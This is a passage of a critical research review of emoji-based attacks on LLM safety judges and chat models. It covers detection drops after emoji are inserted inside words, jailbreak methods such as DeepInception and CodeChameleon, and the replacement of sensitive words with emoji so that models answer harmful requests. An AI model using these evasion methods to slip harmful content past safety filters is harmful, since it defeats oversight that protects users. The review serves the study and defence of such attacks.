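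ShieldLM lowers the average considerably. It flagged about 1,123 of the unaltered texts and only about 43 of those with emoji at chosen positions. The average for the other three judges falls from 84.5% to 47.6%, a loss of 37 points, compared with 46.5 when ShieldLM is included. ShieldLM's steep drop could come from a parsing problem rather than a misjudgement of the content. Judge models write their verdicts as text, and a judge that has trouble with garbled input may write something that contains no clear verdict. If the program that reads the output counts this as "not unsafe", the ratio falls even though the judge never called the text safe. A sample of ShieldLM's raw outputs would show whether this happened.

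WildGuard flagged the most texts after emoji insertion, 56.4%, but it had also flagged the most beforehand. Llama Guard 2 kept the largest share of its original detections, about 65%, compared with 61% for WildGuard, 43% for Llama Guard and 4% for ShieldLM. An earlier version of the paper describes WildGuard as consistently having the highest ratio, but its own figures put Llama Guard 2 ahead by 11 points after splitting.

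Llama Guard 2 also lost far fewer points to splitting than its predecessor, 6.7 against 16.7. The two models differ in tokeniser, base model and training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the tokeniser.

Choosing the positions had the smallest and most consistent effect, between 3.9 and 6.2 points for every judge. With 1,432 texts, a cautious margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 3.7 points. The effect exceeds that for all four judges, though only just for Llama Guard, and its consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation. The gain is still small, since putting the emoji anywhere, with no knowledge of a judge's embeddings, already produces about nine-tenths of the fall.

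The 18.3-point difference between spaces and emoji may partly reflect where they were placed. Wei and colleagues placed these emoji at random, but they normally put a space at the midpoint of a word and may have done so here. Position probably explains little of the difference, though, because even deliberately chosen positions gain only about five points over random ones.

The effect of splitting alone is more surprising. The loss was almost twice the 12 points in the test on short phrases, even though longer texts give the judge more context. A longer text also has more words to split, and if most of them are broken, the context is as damaged as the offensive words. Extra context therefore seems to protect a judge only if some of it stays intact. The phrases and the texts also come from different sources, and a judge that flags more of the originals has more detections to lose.

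### Why the commercial judges did not miss more

Wei and colleagues gave the same texts to four commercial judges, which did not miss more of the texts when emoji were inserted. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI chat model, flagged 58.3% of the unaltered texts and 84.3% of those with emoji.

GPT-3.5 judged about 597 of the unaltered texts safe. It must have switched to "unsafe" on at least 372 of those, more than three in five, once emoji were inserted. ShieldLM detected almost none of the harmful texts with emoji, while GPT-3.5 flagged more of them as unsafe than any of the open models did.

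Wei and colleagues suggest that the commercial models had seen similar data in training, which is plausible because the harmful texts come from collections that had been public for some time. But if GPT-3.5 had learned to recognise these texts as harmful, it should have flagged them in their original form, and it did worse on the originals than every open judge. Familiarity with the texts could help keep a judge's score steady when emoji are added, but it doesn't explain why emoji would raise a mediocre score by 26 points.

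The explanation is more plausible if "similar data" means harmful text with odd symbols in it. Developers train models on examples of known tricks, and a model trained on many disguised harmful texts may learn to treat the disguise as a sign of harm. But this is hard to tell apart from the main alternative explanation, that odd formatting alone makes a model more likely to flag a text, since both predict that GPT-3.5 would flag a text partly because it has emoji inside its words.

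A third possibility, that GPT-3.5 is better at reading broken words, could explain a level score but not a higher one. Llama 2 can often read such words, and a larger commercial model might do so more reliably. But even perfect reading would only bring GPT-3.5 back to the 58.3% it scored on intact words, so something else must have raised its score.

That push need not have been strong, because the cut-off for "unsafe" was a score of 5. If GPT-3.5 gave many of the unaltered texts a 4, emoji would only have to raise its scores slightly to move hundreds of them to the cut-off. The average scores before and after insertion would show how large the change was.

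GPT-3.5's ratio also appears to have been sensitive to the set-up. In the earlier version of the paper, it flagged 48.5% of the harmful responses, and Wei and colleagues left it out of the experiment because it did much worse than the open judges. The open judges' averages are the same in both versions, so the texts probably did not change. The difference of about ten points more likely comes from the instructions to GPT-3.5, the scoring rule or the release of the model, any of which can change when researchers use a general chat model as a judge. In the earlier version, GPT-3.5 also flagged fewer newly generated answers on average when they contained emoji, which does not fit easily with any of the three explanations.

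The comparison lacks a set of harmless texts with the same emoji in the same kinds of places. Two judges could each flag 84 out of 100 harmful texts with emoji, and so have the same unsafe prediction ratio, while one flags 5 out of 100 harmless texts with emoji and the other flags 80. The first would be a good safety filter. The second would mostly be detecting emoji, and a service that used it would block many harmless messages. The results so far don't show whether GPT-3.5 is like the first judge, like the second, or somewhere in between.

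Testing harmless texts would also help to separate the explanations. If GPT-3.5 tends to flag broken words in general, it should flag recipes and train timetables more often when emoji are inserted inside their words. If it has learned something more specific about disguised harmful content, it should pass most of these texts. Placing emoji between whole words would show whether the model responds to the emoji or to the breaks. These tests do not require access to the model's internals.

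It is harder to find out what happens inside the model without its weights. *Improving Safety and Security of Neural Networks* (Erichson, 2025), a set of slides by one of the paper's co-authors, lists the difference between models as something the team would still like to understand. The suggestion about training data therefore remains a guess, though a reasonable one. GPT-3.5's rise does not show that commercial judges are immune to emoji, and the open judges' fall may not be typical of all judges.

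### Friendly and offensive emoji after whole words

Emoji impaired three of the four open judges more than spaces did, which suggests that the meaning of the emoji may play a part. Wei and colleagues give the example of a smiley that softens the tone of a toxic message. They also note that emoji can be ambiguous, since a skull may stand for laughter or death.

In the test on intact phrases, adding a smiley tended to lower Llama Guard's unsafe probability, while adding a middle finger tended to raise it. This is evidence that the emoji's meaning matters.

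The probability comes from two raw scores, or logits, that the model gives to the words "safe" and "unsafe". If these are s and u, the softmax function turns them into a probability:

P(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

The probability depends only on the difference between u and s. It is 50% when they are equal, 73% when u is higher by 1, 88% when u is higher by 2, and 99.3% when u is higher by 5. Suppose a smiley lowers u by 1 and leaves s alone. A phrase at 73% drops to 50%, while a phrase at 99.3% drops only to 98.2%. A chart of probabilities would therefore show a much larger drop for the first phrase, even though the smiley changed the scores by the same amount.

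For this reason, the emoji after a phrase will rarely change the verdict on an insult that Llama Guard recognises with confidence. It matters most for phrases that start near 50%. Phrases that start near zero can hardly fall and those near 100% can hardly rise, so the size of the average change depends a good deal on where the phrases started. The change in u − s would be a fairer measure of each emoji's effect.

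The smiley lowered the probability and the middle finger raised it, which is hard to explain without meaning or association. If any symbol at the end of a phrase interfered with Llama Guard's classification, both emoji should have lowered the probability. Both are extreme cases, however, and a neutral symbol such as a cardboard box would have made a good third condition. It would show whether the smiley lowers the probability because it is friendly, or whether most emoji lower it and only rude ones don't.

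Llama Guard may not have made a mistake here, either. The middle finger adds a second insult, so a higher probability is correct. A smiley after a mild insult can turn it into teasing between friends, and a person might also judge the message less harshly. This softening would be a problem if it also applied to content that is harmful whatever its tone, such as instructions for a crime, but tests on offensive phrases of two or three words can't show whether it does.

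The test also provides little evidence about ambiguity, because it used a smiley and a middle finger, and few emoji have a clearer tone. A better test would use emoji like the skull, ideally in sentences where either reading makes sense. To support the ambiguity explanation, a judge's probabilities would have to move towards 50%, not just become more lenient.

Models and people also differ in how they interpret emoji. A project report by the paper's team on SoS-VO, an online hub for security research, links negative emoji to more unsafe verdicts and says that Llama Guard and GPT-3.5 classify emoji differently. It attributes this difference to training data and architecture. It also says that people of different ages read some emoji differently, so whether an emoji counts as friendly or offensive depends partly on who is asked. A filter's developers therefore can't assume that a list of dangerous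 emoji will work for the next model.

Emoji can also change models' judgements outside safety filtering. Zhang (2025) found in *Emoti-Attack* that sequences of emoji around an unchanged text could flip the emotion that language models assigned to it.

These results don't show how much of the 18.3-point difference between spaces and emoji comes from the emoji's meaning. A friendly emoji inside a word may both soften the text and break up the word, and the two effects may not simply add together. Emoji also usually take more tokens than a space, so they put more unfamiliar material between the two halves of a word. WildGuard's results were about the same with spaces and emoji, which suggests that neither the meaning nor the extra tokens affected it much. Either could explain the difference for the other three judges.

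### Other separators and the number of emoji

Wei and colleagues also tried other characters as separators. All of them markedly lowered the share of texts that Llama Guard flagged, and choosing where to insert them lowered it further. Emoji are therefore one of many ways to produce token segmentation bias, and removing every emoji would leave the other separators in place.

The same experiment could help show whether the emoji's meaning matters. A good comparison would be a symbol that means nothing to a reader but takes as many tokens as an emoji. If it brought Llama Guard down to about 39%, as emoji at random positions did, the extra tokens would be enough to explain the result. If Llama Guard stayed near the 64.6% it reached with spaces, the emoji's meaning would be the better explanation. Wei and colleagues discuss only the general fall with the other separators and don't make this comparison.

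The effect may not be limited to English. The project report on SoS-VO mentions a preliminary test with a Chinese version of Llama 3.1, in which emoji again lowered the unsafe prediction ratio. The team takes this as evidence that the attack works regardless of language. One more language is weak evidence for that, and the report gives no figures. Chinese is still a sensible choice because it is normally written without spaces between words, so a method that depended on English word boundaries would probably have failed.

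Wei and colleagues also varied the number of emoji in each text, with Llama Guard and Llama Guard 2 as the judges. They report a "gradual increase in unsafe prediction ratios" as they inserted more emoji. Taken literally, this means that the judges caught more of the harmful texts when there were more emoji. But in the same sentence, they attribute the result to a shift in the embeddings that deceives the judges, which would make the judges catch fewer. The earlier version of the paper has the same contradiction.

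The share of texts flagged cannot have increased steadily as emoji were added, because both judges flagged fewer texts with emoji in the main experiment. Llama Guard flagged 81.3% of the texts with no emoji and 39.0% with emoji at random positions, while Llama Guard 2 went from 79.1% to 55.9%. "Increase" is almost certainly a slip for "decrease", or the sentence was meant to describe the share of texts that the judges missed.

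The main results allow one other reading. The ratio could fall sharply with the first few emoji, then rise a little with each additional one because the text looks increasingly odd. That would make the wording correct and would fit the suspicion of odd formatting that may explain GPT-3.5's behaviour. But it would not fit Wei and colleagues' explanation, in which the embeddings move further away and the judges are misled more as emoji accumulate.

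How the number of emoji affects detection matters for filter design. If more emoji always mean more misses, the most effective attacks are also the easiest to spot, since hardly anyone writes a message with an emoji in every other word. If the first few emoji cause most of the misses, a filter that flags only texts with an unusual number of emoji will catch the wrong ones. Wei and colleagues say that even a small number can be enough to evade detection. That seems hard to reconcile with a gradual effect, under which a few emoji should lower the ratio only a little, although a small effect may be enough for a text that the judge only just flagged without emoji.

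## Emoji in a jailbroken model's own answers: ten judge models compared

Users of a chat service can't edit an answer before the judge reads it, so in a real attack the target model has to write the emoji itself. Wei and colleagues took jailbreaks that already worked and led the target model to use emoji in its answers.

Their target model was gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI chat model from 2023. They began with seven published jailbreak methods and dropped three that had fewer than five successes against it. Of the remaining four, DeepInception and ReNeLLM set a request inside a fictional scene, CodeChameleon presents it as a programming task, and Jailbroken changes its format, for example with an encoding. Together, the four methods had 552 successful prompts. Under the lenient rule used here, a prompt was successful if the answer contained no stock refusal phrase.

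Ten judge models assessed the answers with and without emoji. Four were the open safety models from the experiment on fixed texts. The other six were general-purpose models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and two reasoning models, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini, which write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The other five general-purpose models used the ten-point scale described earlier.

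### How far detection fell

These are the unsafe prediction ratios over all 552 prompts. The last two columns are arithmetic on the published figures.

| Judge model | Without emoji | With emoji | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 44.9% | 31.0% | −13.9 | −31% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 56.7% | 45.7% | −11.0 | −19% |
| ShieldLM | 58.3% | 25.0% | −33.3 | −57% |
| WildGuard | 69.2% | 46.9% | −22.3 | −32% |
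| GPT-3.5 | 54.3% | 46.7% | −7.6 | −14% |
| GPT-4 | 84.1% | 77.5% | −6.6 | −8% |
| Gemini | 62.7% | 56.7% | −6.0 | −10% |
| Claude | 59.2% | 47.3% | −11.9 | −20% |
| DeepSeek | 69.4% | 70.7% | +1.3 | +2% |
| o3-mini | 65.4% | 56.9% | −8.5 | −13% |
| Average | 62.4% | 50.4% | −12.0 | −19% |

ShieldLM alone accounts for more than a quarter of the average fall, and the other nine judges lost 9.6 points on average. The safety models' average fell by about 20 points, from 57.3% to 37.2%, while the six general-purpose models lost between six and seven points on average. Claude was an exception among the general-purpose models and lost about as much as Llama Guard 2.

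With 552 answers in each condition, a cautious margin of error for one judge is about six points. The drops for GPT-4 and Gemini are therefore close to what chance could produce, and DeepSeek's small rise could easily be chance. The true margins are probably wider, because answers to the same jailbreak method tend to be similar and so provide less information than 552 unrelated answers would.

In a summary for general readers, Wei and colleagues put the fall at "over 14%" for ten models. The average fall for the eight judges other than DeepSeek and o3-mini is 14.1 points, so they probably calculated the figure before adding the reasoning models. They also state in the paper that all the tested models are vulnerable, which doesn't fit DeepSeek's result.

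### Differences between the jailbreak methods

Ten judges and four methods make 40 pairs. The ratio fell in 31 of them, rose in eight and stayed the same in one. The rises are easier to understand if the two groups of judges are kept apart. This table gives the average change in percentage points for each group, with every judge counting equally:

| Jailbreak method | Prompts | Four safety models | Six general-purpose models |
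|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 57 | −29.0 | +6.2 |
| ReNeLLM | 93 | −25.6 | −20.8 |
| Jailbroken | 197 | −21.2 | −1.2 |
| CodeChameleon | 205 | −14.3 | −8.8 |

The safety models flagged fewer answers with emoji than without for all four jailbreak methods. For the general-purpose models, the effect depended almost entirely on the method. With emoji, they flagged far fewer ReNeLLM answers, barely fewer Jailbroken answers, and slightly more DeepInception answers.

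Five of the eight rises were on DeepInception. Wei and colleagues think the target model probably didn't insert enough emoji in these cases. That is hard to believe for DeepInception. ShieldLM flagged 41 of the 57 plain answers but only two of those with emoji, so there were enough emoji to make it miss nearly everything. Too few emoji would also have left a judge's ratio roughly unchanged, but Gemini flagged 22 of the plain answers and 37 of those with emoji.

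Two other explanations remain. The general-purpose models may treat a story full of emoji as suspicious, as GPT-3.5 may have done with the fixed texts. Or the DeepInception answers with emoji may have been more harmful than the plain ones. The second possibility affects the whole experiment, because the target model wrote a new answer each time.

### Were the answers still as harmful?

A person who asks a chat model for a cake recipe, and then for the same recipe with emoji, will get two different recipes. The second may be shorter or more playful, and it may leave out the oven temperature. A judge scoring the recipes for usefulness would be right to give the second one a lower score.

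The same could have happened here. An older chat model made to write in an unusual way may give a vaguer answer, and a judge may be right to pass a vague answer. Wei and colleagues report no human ratings of the answers, so some of the lower scores may be correct.

Even without emoji to mislead it, the average judge passed 38% of the plain answers. On the 205 plain CodeChameleon answers, GPT-4 flagged 151 and Llama Guard only 48. Wei and colleagues suggest that the programming format misleads judges as well as target models. It's also possible that many of these answers contained little harm, in which case Llama Guard was more accurate than its score implies.

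The percentages for the answers with emoji fit the same totals as those without: 57, 93, 197 and 205. Perhaps all 552 prompts also succeeded with emoji. Or perhaps Wei and colleagues selected the prompts that had worked without emoji and kept whatever the target model wrote the second time, including refusals. In that case, a judge that correctly passed a refusal would be marked as having missed a harmful answer. Wei and colleagues don't specify which they did.

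ReNeLLM provides the best evidence that the content became milder. All ten judges flagged fewer of its answers with emoji, including the two that Wei and colleagues consider most robust. GPT-4's flagging rate fell by 6.5 points and DeepSeek's by 16.1. Both judges resist emoji elsewhere, so they would be unlikely to flag fewer answers on this one method unless the answers themselves had changed. But half of the judges flagged more of DeepInception's answers with emoji, so a general weakening of the content can't explain all the results.

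### The fixed texts as a comparison

The commercial judges, GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, flagged between 91% and 97% of the existing texts without emoji, and between 0.6 and 2.2 percentage points more when emoji were added at random positions. When the jailbroken model wrote new answers with emoji, the judges' detection rates fell by 6.6, 6.0 and 11.9 points respectively.

Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to the judges' familiarity with the fixed texts, since no judge had seen the new answers before. This is possible, but two other explanations seem at least as plausible.

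One possible explanation is that most of the fixed texts were easy and scored well above the cut-off. The new answers were closer to it, since Claude flagged only 59% of them without emoji, so a small reduction in scores would change more verdicts. This can't explain GPT-3.5's result, because its ratio on the fixed texts started low and still went up.

The other explanation is that the new answers had changed, unlike the fixed texts. This fits GPT-3.5 as well as the other models. If so, adding emoji to a given text doesn't make these models more lenient, and their losses on the new answers occur because those answers are milder.

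If that is right, we can roughly estimate how much of the safety models' fall the emoji themselves caused. Suppose the general-purpose models' loss of 6.6 points measures how much milder the answers became, and that the safety models would have responded to this in the same way. Subtracting 6.6 from the safety models' loss of 20.1 points leaves 13.5, about two-thirds of the total. Both assumptions are uncertain. Emoji may also make the general-purpose models more likely to judge an answer harmful, which would hide part of the change in content. Still, only a very large change in content could explain the safety models' whole fall, and the results on the fixed texts show independently that emoji can mislead them.

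To test whether the emoji themselves lowered the ratio, a researcher can simply delete them from the new answers and give those answers to the judges again. If the ratio returns to the level of the plain answers, the emoji were responsible, and if it stays low, the content had changed. Wei and colleagues don't report this test.

People can also check whether rewriting an answer has changed how harmful it is. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels agreed in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed the harm.

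The judges' verdicts changed anyway. The judge from HarmBench, a public safety test, missed 12% of the harmful originals and 36% of the same material told as stories. The miss rate rose from 50% to 70% for Google's ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on the stories than on the originals, but it also raised more false alarms. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each one counts for two percentage points, and WildGuard's rise is from one miss to six.

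Eiras and colleagues also added harmless text before and after the harmful answers, which they left unchanged. WildGuard then missed all 50. So judges can fail even when the harm stays the same, and some of the misses in the emoji experiment were probably of this kind, but we can't tell how many from Wei and colleagues' results.

### Which emoji the target model used

The main experiment used a smiley. Wei and colleagues repeated the CodeChameleon part with other emoji, including a smiling face with a halo, a smiling devil, a hand sign that is probably the middle finger they discuss, and a mixture of several emoji. These are the shares of answers that each judge flagged:

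| Judge model | No emoji | Smiley | Halo | Devil | Hand sign | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 23.4% | 12.2% | 7.3% | 15.3% | 9.8% | 23.3% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 41.5% | 31.2% | 14.6% | 32.5% | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| ShieldLM | 38.5% | 18.5% | 9.8% | 24.1% | 10.8% | 27.2% |
| WildGuard | 47.8% | 32.2% | 16.6% | 35.0% | 24.0% | 25.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.3% | 21.5% | 14.4% | 43.3% | 57.4% | 38.8% |
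| GPT-4 | 73.7% | 58.0% | 92.7% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| Gemini | 53.2% | 43.4% | 20.5% | 43.8% | 52.5% | 33.5% |
| Claude | 55.1% | 39.0% | 20.0% | 43.3% | 28.9% | 45.6% |
| DeepSeek | 51.2% | 58.5% | 49.3% | 62.6% | 82.8% | 73.3% |
| o3-mini | 49.8% | 37.1% | 18.5% | 38.4% | 31.9% | 29.6% |

The four safety models flagged fewer answers whichever emoji the target model used. Wei and colleagues conclude that these judges respond mainly to how the emoji split words and less to what the emoji mean. The drop with every emoji supports this conclusion, but its size varied a lot. WildGuard flagged 35.0% of the answers with the devil emoji and less than half as many with the halo emoji.

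The emoji's friendliness doesn't explain these differences. Unlike in the test on short, intact phrases, Llama Guard was more lenient with the hand sign than with the smiley, as were the other three safety models.

For the commercial models, Wei and colleagues report that the halo lowered the ratio, except with GPT-4, and that toxic emoji had the opposite effect in most cases. Their figures don't quite support the second claim. Of the six general-purpose models' 12 results for the devil and the hand sign, six are above the level without emoji and six are below it. But ten of the 12 are above the result for the smiley, so these models usually flag an answer more readily with a rude or devilish emoji than with a friendly one.

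Six judges from across both groups, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, ShieldLM, WildGuard, Claude and o3-mini, flagged the fewest answers with the halo, then the hand sign, then the smiley, and the most with the devil. These models come from several developers and don't all share a tokeniser, so the way each one splits an emoji probably doesn't explain the shared order. However, they all judged the same answers, and the target model wrote a new set for each emoji. Even the number of answers seems to vary, because the percentages fit a total of 203 for the devil and 206 for the mixture. The simplest explanation is that the sets differed in how harmful they were or in how many emoji they contained.

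GPT-4's results make the first of these harder to accept. GPT-4 flagged 190 of the 205 answers with the halo and 151 of the plain ones, while Llama Guard flagged 15 of those with the halo. If GPT-4 was right, the answers with the halo were the most harmful, and Llama Guard missed at least 175 of them. If GPT-4 was reacting to the halo itself, its score is not evidence about the content. A person could settle this by reading a few dozen of the answers.

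GPT-4 is also less steady than Wei and colleagues suggest when they call it "extremely robust". The share of answers it flagged rose with the halo, the devil, the hand sign and the mixture, but fell by 15.7 points with the ordinary smiley. Llama Guard's share fell by only 11.2 points with the smiley, although it was much lower to begin with.

The mixture was no more effective than repeating a single well-chosen emoji. Llama Guard's result was 23.3% with the mixture and 23.4% without any emoji.

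Wei and colleagues also compared the smiley with a string of odd characters that a program had optimised to mislead Llama Guard. Llama Guard flagged only 8.8% of CodeChameleon answers containing the string, fewer than with the smiley. But the other three safety models flagged more answers with the string than without it, and ShieldLM's rate rose from 38.5% to 90.7%. The smiley, by contrast, lowered detection by all four models. ShieldLM's result also shows that it can return an unsafe verdict even when an answer contains odd characters. If it has trouble producing a clear verdict when there are emoji inside words, the cause must be something about the broken words.

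### DeepSeek, o3-mini and the case for reasoning judges

A judge that reasons before it answers might work out a broken word, or note that the emoji are irrelevant, and then judge the content. Wei and colleagues expect strong reasoning models to be a good basis for judges. They describe DeepSeek as robust and o3-mini as still sensitive, but don't know what causes the difference.

DeepSeek's overall ratio hardly moved because large changes cancelled out. Here are the numbers of answers that the two models flagged, worked out from the percentages:

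| Jailbreak method | Prompts | DeepSeek, without and with emoji | o3-mini, without and with emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 57 | 38, 47 | 29, 38 |
| ReNeLLM | 93 | 71, 56 | 75, 48 |
| Jailbroken | 197 | 169, 167 | 155, 152 |
| CodeChameleon | 205 | 105, 120 | 102, 76 |
| All | 552 | 383, 390 | 361, 314 |

DeepSeek and o3-mini moved in the same direction on three of the four methods. Both flagged nine more DeepInception answers, slightly fewer Jailbroken answers and clearly fewer ReNeLLM answers. On CodeChameleon, DeepSeek flagged 15 more answers and o3-mini flagged 26 fewer. That difference of 41 answers makes up most of the 54-answer gap between their overall changes. Calling one model "robust" and the other "sensitive" therefore overstates a difference that comes mostly from how they respond to emoji in answers to programming tasks.

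DeepSeek's ratio on those tasks also varied with the emoji, from 49.3% with the halo to 82.8% with the hand sign. Emoji rarely made it miss more answers, which is what matters most in a safety filter. But a judge whose ratio rises by more than 30 points when the emoji is rude may also flag harmless messages that contain one, and Wei and colleagues didn't test any such messages.

These results are weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a judge withstand emoji. DeepSeek and o3-mini differ in developer, size and training, and the experiment didn't include a version of either model without reasoning. Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a judge withstands emoji, since o3-mini's fall of 8.5 points was larger than that of GPT-4, which doesn't reason in this way. A different experiment could test whether reasoning helps by having one model judge the same answers with its reasoning switched on and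 off.

### Newer judge models

All ten judges are now old, and developers have released several successors. *AprielGuard* (2025), which introduces another safety model, describes the main ones. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters and also processes images. Qwen3Guard is a family of multilingual models that check both requests and answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with 20 or 120 billion parameters, reason about a text before they classify it.

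As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the emoji experiment on any of these. Most later emoji studies, including Cui and colleagues' and *Are LLMs Safe Beyond Text* (2026), test chat models rather than judges. The closest to a repeat is *SelfGrader*'s emoji test of its own detector. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares safety judges, including Qwen3Guard, but on Chinese questions and answers.

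The closest evidence on two of the newer judges comes from an experiment without emoji. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 600 answers from a public jailbreak collection, half of them harmful and half refusals. They added a fixed piece of text before or after each answer but left the answer itself unchanged, so the objection that the content changed doesn't apply. Eight judges assessed both versions, and the researchers counted how often a judge that had been right about the original was wrong about the new version.

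Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable mainly to a preface that presented the text as educational, which changed 34 of its 277 correct "unsafe" verdicts (12.3%) to "safe". The effect was consistent across runs, with 11.9% changing in all three repeats. Other additions, which altered an answer's tone without adding a claim, changed 1.7% of its correct verdicts. No addition changed more than 1.2% of the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model's correct verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% of answers on which its verdict varied across repeated runs on the same text.

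An emoji after a whole word also changes the tone without changing the words, and Llama Guard 4 would probably lose only a few points to emoji placed this way. But emoji can split words too, and none of the additions changed anything inside a word, so these results don't measure how well Llama Guard 4 or gpt-oss-safeguard reads split words.

The reasoning model did best here, as DeepSeek did with emoji, but reasoning is again only one possible cause. The judge's instructions also had a large effect. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chat model, changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when a short refusal preceded the harmful text. With stricter instructions to ignore tone and grade only the usable harmful content, it changed 1.7%. Wei and colleagues' results for general-purpose judges therefore apply to each model only with the instructions it was given. GPT-4 had a different scoring scale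 from the other five, which may explain part of its high ratio.

Zhou and colleagues also measured how often each judge gave different verdicts on identical input, which Wei and colleagues don't report. DeepSeek-Chat, a general chat model from the same company as Wei and colleagues' DeepSeek judge, did so 4.8% of the time, which was higher than the effect of any addition. Zhou and colleagues' experiment, with eight judges and up to seven versions of each answer, cost less than $10 in model access fees. A version with emoji inside the words, and with harmless texts alongside the harmful ones, should not cost much more.

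## Emoji in place of words in harmful requests: seven chat models compared

A judge model can only catch harmful text that the target model has already written. Cui and colleagues studied this earlier step by replacing some of the words in harmful requests with emoji and measuring how often chat models answered instead of refusing. Each emoji either stands for a whole word or is only decoration, so no word is split. Their preprint dates from September 2025 and the conference version, *When Smiley Turns Hostile*, from March 2026.

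### The design and its controls

Cui and colleagues used 520 requests from AdvBench, covering 32 topics. A language model rewrote each request with emoji, using some to replace sensitive words and others to make the request look playful. People then corrected any version whose meaning had changed. The researchers tested seven chat models: OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored all the answers, including its own.

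Rewriting a request changes its wording as well as adding emoji, so a comparison with the original can't isolate the emoji. Cui and colleagues therefore tested two more versions, one with the emoji turned back into words and one with the emoji deleted. A harmless sentence shows how the versions differ:

| Version | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm flying at noon |
| With emoji | My ✈️ leaves at noon |
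| Emoji turned into words | My plane leaves at noon |
| Emoji deleted | My leaves at noon |

"My plane leaves at noon" rewords the original sentence without using emoji. If a chat model refused the original but answered this version, the new wording would be the reason.

The table shows harmfulness ratios, the shares of answers that GPT-4o rated 5 out of 5. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how much of the increase over the original request remains when words replace the emoji.

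| Chat model | Original | With emoji | Emoji turned into words | Emoji deleted | Part of the rise that remains in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.00% | 65.76% | 14.00% | 13.00% | 21% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 47.50% | 16.32% | 15.48% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7.69% | 65.19% | 55.19% | 21.90% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.00% | 64.04% | 42.76% | 24.62% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00% | 28.46% | 2.34% | 7.12% | 8% |
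| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.00% | 40.19% | 16.33% | 16.13% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.00% | 39.81% | 30.25% | 32.51% | 76% |
| Average | 1.5% | 50.1% | 25.3% | 18.7% | 49% |

Cui and colleagues also told the models to answer directly and briefly, because the models tended to explain the emoji at length. The researchers don't say whether they added the same instruction to the original requests. If they didn't, the instruction may account for some of the rise, since it could discourage refusals.

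The researchers ran every experiment three times but don't explain how they combined the runs. The ratios for requests with emoji all correspond to whole numbers out of 520, such as 342 for GPT-4o, and averages of three runs would rarely give whole numbers for all seven models. The researchers may have reported one run, or counted each request once by its most common or most harmful result. Counting the most harmful result would inflate the figures. Some control ratios don't correspond to a whole number out of 520. GPT-4o's 14.00% would be 72.8 requests, so that control may have covered fewer requests.

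### How much of the effect survives without emoji

On average, the new wording alone raised the harmfulness ratio from 1.5% to 25.3%, about half of the 50.1% reached when the rewritten requests also contained emoji.

The models differ too much for the average to describe any of them well. GPT-4o gave the most harmful kind of answer to two-thirds of the requests with emoji and to one in seven of those in words, so the emoji accounted for most of these answers. For Llama 3 8B, they accounted for nearly all. But Gemini 1.5 Pro gave such answers to 55.19% of the requests in words, so translating emoji into words before the model read them would have been a poor defence for it.

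All seven models had their highest ratio with emoji, which suggests that emoji do raise it. The increase was about 10 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5 72B, compared with a cautious margin of error of about six points.

The split between the effects of wording and emoji is approximate, because an emoji doesn't always translate back into the word it replaced. A plane emoji could become "plane", "flight" or "travel". In one example from Cui and colleagues, the version in words mentions things that the original request didn't. Wording milder than the original may help a request get past a model's safeguards, which would be an effect of the rewriting rather than the emoji. But a literal translation can also be clumsy, and a model might have answered a more fluent rewording more often.

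When the emoji were deleted, nearly a fifth of the answers still received the top harm rating. This is surprising, because many of the requests must have been as incomplete as "My leaves at noon". In six of the seven models, the average harm score was higher with the emoji deleted than with words in their place. Qwen2.5 72B averaged 3.26 with the emoji deleted, close to its 3.38 with emoji.

Replacing a sensitive word with a gap may therefore be enough to weaken a refusal. The remaining verbs can still suggest that the request concerns something illegal, and the model can guess the rest. An emoji also removes the sensitive word, but it indicates what the word was, which would explain why GPT-4o's ratio was five times as high with emoji as with gaps.

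If this is right, emoji may not be special, because a foreign word or a vague description would also hide the sensitive word while conveying its meaning. Cui and colleagues compared emoji with the plain words and with nothing in their place, but did not test other kinds of substitute.

### Replacing words and decorating the request

Cui and colleagues also tested the two kinds of emoji separately on 50 of the requests. They either turned the replacement emoji back into words and kept the decorative ones, or removed the decorative emoji and kept the replacements.

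| Chat model | All emoji | Only decorative emoji | Only replacement emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 40% | 58% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 36% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64% | 56% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68% | 54% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 0% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 36% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 44% | 10% | 44% |
| Average | 51% | 33% | 47% |

Restoring the sensitive words lowered the ratio by 18 points on average, while removing the decoration lowered it by about four. The difference was clearest in Llama 3 8B, whose ratio was 28% with or without decoration and zero once the words were restored.

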